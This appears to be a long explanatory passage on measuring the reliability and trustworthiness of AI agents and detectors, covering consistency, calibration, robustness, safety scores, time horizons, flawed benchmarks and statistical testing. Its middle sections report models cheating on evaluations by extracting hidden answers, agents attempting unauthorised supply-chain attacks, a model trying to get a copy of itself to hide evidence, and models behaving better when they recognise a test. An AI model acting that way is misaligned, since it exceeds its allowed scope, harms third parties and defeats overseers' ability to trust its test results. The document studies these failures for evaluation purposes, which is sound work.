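The other consistency metrics concern how an agent works. Two of them compare the actions it takes on different runs, one by how often it takes each type of action and the other by their order. Suppose a coding agent reads a file, edits it and tests it on one run, and on the next run edits first, then reads, then tests. Each type of action occurs equally often on both runs, so the frequency score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two changes out of three steps, so the order score is 1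 − 2/3, or about 0.33. The last metric falls as costs, running times and similar quantities vary more between runs. If they typically varied by a fifth of their average, the score would be e^(−0.2), or about 0.82.

These differences matter more to an auditor who has to follow what the agent did, or to a manager with a budget, than to a customer who only wants the refund. Yet outcome, actions and resources each count for a third of the consistency score, which is itself a third of overall reliability, so outcome consistency makes up a ninth of the total. If the steady and erratic agents matched on everything else, their overall scores would differ by only about 0.11.

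### Faults, new formats and rewording

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its accuracy under normal ones:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1

They do this for three kinds of change and average the results. First, they make some of the agent's tools fail, for example by timing out. Then they alter formats, so a departure time of 14:00 becomes 2:00 PM or a database field gets a new name. Finally, they reword the instructions to include the kinds of abbreviations and typing errors real users make. A question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands might become "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"

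On the leaderboard in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, 12 of 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed, but only 2 did when the instructions were reworded. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures better than rewording. This may be partly because the faults were mild. The team's published pseudocode disrupts 20% of tool calls, then retries each disrupted call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so by this account a lasting fault reaches the agent on only about 2% of calls.

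The ratio can mislead when two systems start from different success rates. Suppose the clinic changes its scanner, and the broad detector's success rate falls from 92% to 46% while the narrow detector's stays at 29.1%. The narrow detector would score 1 for robustness and the broad one 0.5, but the broad detector would still find 460 of every 1,000 tumours, compared with 291 for the narrow one. The clinic would have reason to worry about such a large fall, but not to switch to the narrow detector.

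### Confidence that tracks success

To measure predictability, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent after every task to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it had succeeded. They compared these ratings with the actual results in three ways.

*Calibration* compares average confidence with average success. The testers sort the tasks into groups by confidence, take the gap between confidence and success in each group, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1. *Discrimination* is the AUC of the agent's confidence, here the chance that it was more confident about a random success than a random failure, and Princeton's *Methodology* counts a tie as half. The *Brier score* combines the two:

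Brier score = 1 − the average of (*c* − *y*)²

In this formula *c* is the agent's confidence, as a number from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. (Statisticians usually leave out the subtraction from 1, so that lower scores are better.)

Rabanser and colleagues describe two agents that review code. One is 70% confident in everything, and the other is 95% confident when it is right and 30% confident when it is wrong. If both are right about 70% of the time, they score as follows:

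| | Always 70% confident | 95% when right, 30% when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.97 |

The agent that is always 70% confident is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a programmer decide which reviews to check. The other agent's confidence figures are slightly off, yet she could catch every mistake by setting a threshold anywhere between 30% and 95%. The Brier score correctly ranks the second agent higher, and Rabanser and colleagues use it alone as the score for predictability.

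Predictability isn't fully independent of accuracy, because an agent that nearly always fails and reports low confidence is easy to predict. The last-place agent on Princeton's leaderboard succeeded on 16.7% of tasks and had a Brier score of 0.43 (higher is better here), because it was badly overconfident. If it had reported 16.7% confidence every time, it would have scored about 0.86, ahead of the leader's 0.84.

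### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require agents to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, agents serve simulated airline customers by changing bookings and issuing refunds. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the others. An agent with the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong, and removing the faulty tasks improved predictability for almost every agent.

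No company led on every measure. Anthropic's Claude models had the best calibration on both benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 was especially well calibrated on GAIA, where its successor, Opus 4.7, was the only consistently underconfident model. On τ-bench every model was overconfident, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed even a modest ability to flag their own failures. On GAIA, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models, were also among the best at this. Small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. The most capable models from each company broke the fewest rules.

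These five of the 15 agents on Princeton's leaderboard illustrate how the scores combine:

| Place | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability | Safety (separate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 74.6% | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 3rd | 80.0% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 10th | 27.6% | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 13th | 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
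| 15th | 16.7% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The most accurate agent came third. The agent in tenth place succeeded on about half as many tasks as the one in thirteenth. It was steadier and more robust, but mostly in its failures, so a customer who needs to change a booking would do better with the thirteenth-place agent.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, particularly on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The scores support this conclusion, but accuracy is a better guide to reliability than it might suggest. The six most accurate agents on the leaderboard are also the six most reliable. Their order differs between the two measures, however, so a buyer choosing among these agents can't use accuracy alone to rank their reliability.

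Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that a capable enough agent would also be reliable. They grant that a perfectly accurate agent would be perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways.

The rankings could change with the method of testing. Rabanser and colleagues tried only one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) on each benchmark. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that agent rankings also vary with the sample of tasks, their difficulty, the running time and the judge, and that an apparent difference between agents may come from how well particular agents suit particular tasks. Princeton's researchers found that agents could reach the answers to GAIA in a file on the test system or on websites that hosted copies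 of the benchmark. They closed these routes before publishing the final results.

### Why safety is not part of the average

Overall reliability is the average of the consistency, predictability and robustness scores. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because the worst violations are rare, so an average would hide them. For example, an agent that behaves well on 99% of tasks and does something catastrophic on the other 1% could have a safety score of 0.99. Averaging that with the other three scores would make its overall score only 0.0025 lower than if it were perfectly safe. Rabanser and colleagues instead treat safety as a constraint that an agent must satisfy however well it does elsewhere. Princeton's further reason is that breaking a rule differs in kind from failing a task.

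This is the right decision, but the safety score is itself an average:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Each task's severity is set by its worst violation, at 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that wrongly deleted a customer's records on 1 task in 100 would score 0.99, the same as one that committed a low violation on 4 tasks in 100. Most people would much prefer the second agent, so a buyer needs to read the most serious violations as well as the score.

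GPT-4o, an older language model, judged the violations, which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. They describe most violations as low or moderate in severity, but this is hard to reconcile with the leaderboard, where nine of the 15 agents have an average severity above 0.5, worse than a medium violation. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

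For agents that act on other systems or keep a memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends also testing recoverability (roughly, whether people can undo what the agent has done) and governability (roughly, whether they can keep it under control). Both tests would help to distinguish an agent that permanently deletes records from one whose mistakes a clerk can reverse.

### Half the time or four times in five

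Any ranking also depends on how often users need a system to succeed. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, summarises a model's ability at software tasks by its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long the task would take a human, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

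METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Because a system that fails half the time is too unreliable for much practical work, METR also publishes an 80% horizon. This is always shorter for the same model because success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and the size of the gap depends on how steeply the success rate falls.

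Suppose the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is the steepness. If *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is one ninety-ninth of it. A model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours would then manage 80% success on 2-hour tasks, and 99% only on tasks of about 5 minutes.

Because models can differ in steepness, they can also change places. Let agent J have a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a steepness of 0.5, and let agent K have a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a steepness of 1:

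| Length of task | Agent J succeeds | Agent K succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 74% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 67% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 59% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 33% |

Agent J's 50% horizon is twice as long as K's, but its 80% horizon is only 30 minutes, compared with 1 hour for K. Both would meet a specification that only required success on half of all 4-hour tasks. A user who needs an 80% success rate should prefer K and keep the tasks short. A user who can check the results, and would be glad to have even half of her longest projects done, should prefer J.

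### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

A success rate also depends on what testers accept as a success. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same way. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task rules out. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

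| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while over 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, would put it far ahead of both. The ranking therefore depends on the rule used, and METR considers none of the three figures a robust measure of Sol's abilities.

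Counting cheating as failure seems best for judging trustworthiness, because a customer who asks for working software and gets something that only passes the tests has been let down, and may not find out until later. The same rule is less suitable for measuring ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the confidence interval is so wide. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a fair comparison requires giving both models the same instructions.

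### Conduct that nobody thought to forbid

Rabanser and colleagues measured safety by giving the judge a list of rules, such as verifying a customer's identity before opening an account. An agent could lose marks only for breaking one of these rules. Task specifications have the same limitation. For example, someone who asks an agent to fix a program rarely tells it not to attack another company's computers while doing so.

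In simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks tamper with software that other people's systems depend on. AISI published the findings on 28 September 2026.

OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, based partly on a simulation that drew on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks. Gooding notes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent tests of Astra found scope violations and gaps in monitoring.

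Both rankings could be right. OpenAI's tasks came from ordinary work, where opportunities for a serious attack may be rare, while AISI was looking for a particular kind of attack. Suppose one model misbehaves on 5 ordinary tasks in 10,000 and on 30% of tasks that offer a strong temptation, and another misbehaves on 10 ordinary tasks in 10,000 and on 5% of tempting ones. The first model misbehaves less often overall unless more than about 1 task in 500 is tempting. The ranking depends on the operational profile, as it does for the two tumour detectors, but nobody has good records of how often agents meet tempting tasks. Severity also matters, since a single attack on another company may do more damage than hundreds of lesser breaches.

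AISI's findings matter particularly to anyone who plans to let an agent work unsupervised with access to other systems, and the danger also exists outside simulations. AISI has also disclosed that agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its own routine tests, and in October it published an examination of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. OpenAI's simulation is probably closer to most of its customers' daily work, so it matters more to someone who only wants help with routine coding and checks the results.

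A low count of violations is harder to interpret than a low count of missed tumours, because a model may hide its violations. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would consider whether they had learned to avoid detection. It thinks this especially plausible because OpenAI had reported incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. A model with fewer recorded violations than its rival may be better behaved or better at concealment, and METR says outside testers can't tell which without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

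## How much evidence does a comparison need, and is the better-tested system more trustworthy?

The narrow detector found 291 of the clinic's 300 rare tumours and the broad detector found 276. The narrow detector may be better at finding rare tumours, or it may have been lucky with these patients. Whether the clinic can tell depends on how many cases it has, whether both detectors read the same scans, and whether the diagnoses used to score them are correct.

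### Testing both detectors on the same scans

If both detectors read the same 300 scans, the clinic can sort the tumours by which detector found them. Suppose it gets these results:

| | Broad detector found it | Broad detector missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow detector found it | 271 | 20 |
| Narrow detector missed it | 5 | 4 |

The 271 tumours that both detectors found, and the 4 that both missed, favour neither. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, therefore uses only the 25 tumours on which the detectors disagreed. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. Of the 33,554,432 possible sequences of 25 tosses, 68,406 have five heads or fewer. Doubling that number, to count equally uneven splits in the other direction, gives

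*p* = 2 × 68,406 ÷ 33,554,432 ≈ 0.004

If the two detectors were equally good, a split this uneven would happen only about 4 times in 1,000, so luck is a poor explanation for the narrow detector's lead.

The clinic couldn't have calculated this from the totals alone. Totals of 291 and 276 could come from 15 disagreements, all in the narrow detector's favour, which would give a *p*-value of about 0.00006. They could also come from 33 disagreements split 24 to 9, with a *p*-value of about 0.014. Buyers can't tell these cases apart if a maker publishes only detection rates.

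Two systems can also disagree on many cases without the disagreements favouring either one. Transpara's update dropped 24 interval cancers from the highest risk score and added 23. These 47 disagreements are split as evenly as possible, so *p* is 1.

Small tests give little evidence about which detector is better. Five disagreements that all favour one detector give a *p*-value of 0.0625, so a clinic that uses the customary threshold of 0.05 needs at least six. The two detectors disagree on about one rare tumour in 12, so the clinic would need about 70 rare tumours before it could expect six disagreements. The *p*-value calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If the 20 tumours that only the narrow detector found came from four patients with five similar tumours each, they would be closer to four independent cases than to 20.

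### Three thousand cases without a failure

The detectors miss 3% and 8% of rare tumours, so 300 scans produce enough misses to count. Claims about much rarer failures need far more cases. Suppose a buyer wants 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than 1 case in 1,000. If its true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, it would get through *n* independent cases without a failure with probability 0.999^*n*. That probability falls to 5% when

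*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The buyer therefore needs about 3,000 cases without a failure, or about 30,000 to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If the system fails once, the buyer needs about 4,700 cases instead of 3,000.

This test often rejects good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of what the buyer allows, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 cases.

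The buyer also cannot rank two systems from the fact that both passed. Suppose one fails on 1 case in 1,000 and the other on 1 in 2,000, and they never fail on the same case. Over 3,000 shared cases, the buyer should expect about three failures from the worse system and one or two from the better. Even if the worse system failed three times and the better one never failed, the *p*-value would be 0.25. The buyer would need roughly 45,000 cases to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

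### When testing takes 114,000 years

Some systems have to be so reliable that nobody could test them for long enough to confirm it. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical systems in civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini don't think this number is absurd, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

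They consider software that has already run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and an observer who starts with no opinion about its failure rate. For that observer, the chance that the software will run for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that a system keeps running without failure is 91% for the next 100 hours, 50% for the next 1,000 and 10% for the next 9,000. An even chance of another billion hours without failure requires having already observed a billion such hours, which is about 114,000 years.

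An observer who began with a very favourable opinion would need less testing, but would have to justify that opinion, and the maker's record is an obvious source of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded on all of its *n* previous projects, somebody who began with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, leaving a one-in-twelve chance that the next product will fall short. They consider even this optimistic, because new projects differ from old ones. Adding a long failure-free test to a good record helps, but not dramatically.

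Engineers can also have separate teams write two versions of a program, hoping that one will work when the other fails. But some inputs are harder than others, and both versions tend to fail on the harder ones. The clinic's table has the same pattern. If the detectors' misses were independent, we would expect both to miss the same tumour in only about 0.7 of the 300 cases (3% × 8% × 300), but they both missed the same 4. Multiplying two low failure rates can therefore make a pair of systems look much safer than it is.

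Repairing faults as they appear has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold during debugging, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and engineers must run the repaired program for a long time to be confident that it hasn't.

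AI developers often change their systems. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that changing a model, prompt or tool may invalidate earlier evidence, and recommends retesting whatever the change affects. A developer who replaces a well-tested model with a better one may therefore have less evidence about the new system than about the old one.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) concluded in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their basic argument still held. Faster, cheaper computers could simulate far more hours of operation, but engineers then had to worry more about whether the test software worked and whether the method for judging each output was right. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, although other writers had credited them with figures such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people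 can collect about it.

Most comparisons of AI systems don't come near these limits. Testers can easily measure a failure rate of one task in 20. The limits matter for rare disasters, such as an agent wiping a hospital's records, where one system may be much more dangerous than another even though both passed every test.

### Rankings that change with the test

A large test can still give a ranking that another test would reverse. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* therefore recommends tying every failure rate to a specific version of the measurement procedure. Suppose one agent completes 95% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and another completes 85% and 60%. The first leads only if fewer than a third of the tasks are hard. Even when the tasks stay the same, if the agents' totals on 100 tasks differ by two, a judge who gets five verdicts wrong can reverse their order.

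The way analysts count failures also matters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* examines 479 disengagements, or occasions when a self-driving car left autonomous mode, from four companies' tests in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Ranking the companies by total disengagements gives a different order from ranking them by disengagements per mile. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, and under a simple model this trend was close to statistically significant. But Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as that model assumed. Once the analysis allowed for this extra variation, the decline was indistinguishable from no change.

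Test software can have an even larger effect. *ARC Prize's OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 on a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions. The score depends on how many games a model solves and how efficiently it solves them compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also uses features that OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

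| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%. It did better with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history.

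Comparing scores from different harnesses is therefore misleading. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, describes how Astra's 99.9% spread widely beside Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW itself had printed the comparison without that caveat. Astra still leads by 62.7% to 7.8% when both use the Standard harness, so the comparison ranked the models correctly but exaggerated the gap. With two models closer in ability, the same mistake could have reversed the order.

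ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model performs with its maker's own features. The Provider Adapter seems more relevant to judging trustworthiness, because customers depend on a whole product and not on a model alone. But a fair comparison would require testing every rival with its own maker's features. It would also need harder games, since a better model could hardly score above 99.9%.

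### Tests with the wrong answers

Suppose six of the 20 tumours that only the narrow detector found turn out to be harmless shadows. The narrow detector would then have raised six false alarms on scans that the broad detector correctly cleared. The split of 20 to 5 would become 14 to 11, and the *p*-value would rise from 0.004 to 0.69. Six wrong labels among 300 scans would be enough to erase the evidence that either detector was better. Such errors may well fall on scans where the detectors disagree, because an ambiguous scan is hard for both detectors and for the radiologist who labels it.

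Coding tests have had a much worse problem. SWE-bench Verified, which developers widely used to compare models, is a set of 500 programming problems based on real bug reports. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed to solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features it didn't include. The review focused on problems that were difficult for a model, so 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. But it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of all 500. If no model could solve any of those legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

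The flaws gave an advantage to models that had seen the answers, so they could change the order of the models as well as lower their scores. OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which must have been in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. Those problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. A buyer who chose the top model could have been choosing the one that had seen the most of the test in training.

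OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. An automated review with human supervision identified 200 broken tasks out of 731, and a separate team of engineers identified 249. Some of the tests were too strict, while others checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, which is more than the share that were sound, so by these counts at least 8 to 14 percentage points of that score came from broken tasks.

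OpenAI competes in the rankings it was criticising, so outside checks are valuable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, also labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### Systems that recognise a test

Testing works as evidence only if a system behaves in use as it did in the test. A detector usually can't tell whether a scan comes from a patient or a test archive, but a language model may recognise a test. While working on one SWE-bench problem, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that hidden tests would check the new behaviour, although OpenAI hadn't shown it the tests. This shows that the model had inferred that its work would be graded, but it doesn't show any misconduct, since a human programmer might write the same thing.

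A system's ability to recognise tests becomes dangerous when it changes what the system does. For example, one agent might break a rule on 1 real task in 100, but recognise nine tests in ten and break no rules in those. Another might break a rule on 1 task in 500, whether or not it is being tested. In 3,000 tests, the first agent should break about three rules and the second about six. The first therefore looks twice as safe, although it breaks rules five times as often in real use.

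Running more tests of the same kind would only make testers more confident in the wrong ranking. They would do better to make the tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work, or to compare test results with records of what the agents do for customers. The 3,000-case calculation has the same weakness, because it assumes that the test cases are representative of those in actual use.

### Trustworthy without the evidence

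On Kelp and Simion's view, evidence affects whether people should trust a system but doesn't make the system any more or less trustworthy. The jokester's victim, for example, is trustworthy despite the false evidence against her. They compare her case to the difference between truth and justified belief, since a statement can be true even if nobody has good reason to believe it. This suggests that a misleading test can affect whether the clinic should trust a detector, but not how trustworthy the detector is.

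Engineers make a similar distinction when they estimate risk. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* distinguishes the actual probability of a dangerous failure, which people generally can't know, from the probability that an assessor calculates from the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 argument about testing also depends on this distinction. They thought that engineers might build a system that met an extremely demanding safety goal but be unable to find out that it did until after a great deal of use.

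The ISO/IEC definition, by contrast, requires a trustworthy system to meet expectations "in a verifiable way". Suppose a flight computer would fail less than once in a billion hours, but nobody could demonstrate it. It could count as trustworthy to that standard on Kelp and Simion's account, but not under the ISO/IEC definition. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, similarly describe trustworthiness as what makes someone "demonstrably worthy of trust", a phrase they take from the philosopher Sutrop.

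The two views differ less than they seem to, because a system can be verifiable without having been verified. Suppose the clinic has two copies of the broad detector, and engineers have tested one of them thoroughly. The other copy would pass the same tests, so it is just as verifiable, and it would be strange to call it less trustworthy because nobody has run them. Their real disagreement is about systems that nobody *could* check, such as the flight computer, or a model whose maker allows no outside testing.

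The way people ordinarily speak supports Kelp and Simion. Durán and Pozzi mention a woman who worked as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification. When the fraud came out, her patients learned that she had never been trustworthy. Nobody would say she became untrustworthy that day. The same is true of a detector that turns out to have been trained on the test scans. But ISO/IEC's requirement makes sense for a product standard, because buyers can't act on a fact that nobody can discover, and if makers could claim trustworthiness without offering any way to check it, dishonest makers would claim it too.

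### What justifies belief in a system's reliability

People still need grounds for believing that a system is reliable. One approach is to look inside it and explain how it reaches its answers. Durán and Pozzi point out that if a second program produces the explanations, someone has to check that program, perhaps with a third, and so on. Even a correct explanation of how a detector classified a scan doesn't show that it classified the scan correctly.

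The alternative they discuss is computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek first developed for computer simulations in 2018. On this view, people can be justified in believing a system's outputs without opening the "black box", provided that the system produces scientifically valuable outputs more often than not. They judge whether it does by three kinds of indicator:

- technical performance, including error rates and whether the methods of testing suit the purpose
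- scientific practice, including how well the system and its data draw on established theories and findings
- scrutiny by other people, including scientific debate and independent tests

Durán and Pozzi illustrate the value of scrutiny with BenevolentAI, a drug discovery system that identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team behind the system then advised caution for those patients. The debate gave people better grounds for using the system's suggestion, although the software hadn't changed.

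Computational reliabilism fits the view that a system's reliability is distinct from the evidence for it, and it is realistic about how doctors come to rely on tests and drugs they can't fully explain. But its standard of "more often than not" is too low for many uses. Durán and Pozzi raise the case of a generally reliable medical system that wrongly tells one cancer patient that she is healthy. The system still counts as reliable, and it is unclear whether doctors should keep relying on it without reviewing how it works. The standard also doesn't rank systems, since a detector that finds 55% of tumours and one that finds 99% both meet it.

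Durán and Pozzi also worry that people rarely have all the relevant indicators, so the few they have can count for too much. They call this the "tyranny of the few". For example, a clinic with sound indicators only for rare tumours could choose the narrow detector for general screening.

People can also give too much weight to the amount of evidence. Suppose an established detector has missed 300 of 10,000 tumours, and a new one has missed 1 of 100. The large number of tests shows that the established detector's miss rate is very close to 3%. The new detector's could plausibly be as high as 5.4%, but somebody who began with no opinion should expect it to be about 2%, and should think the new detector about 80% likely to be the better one. The new detector is therefore probably more trustworthy at finding tumours, even though it has been tested less. A clinic that can't risk a miss rate above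 4% still has good reason to rely on the established one until more results arrive.
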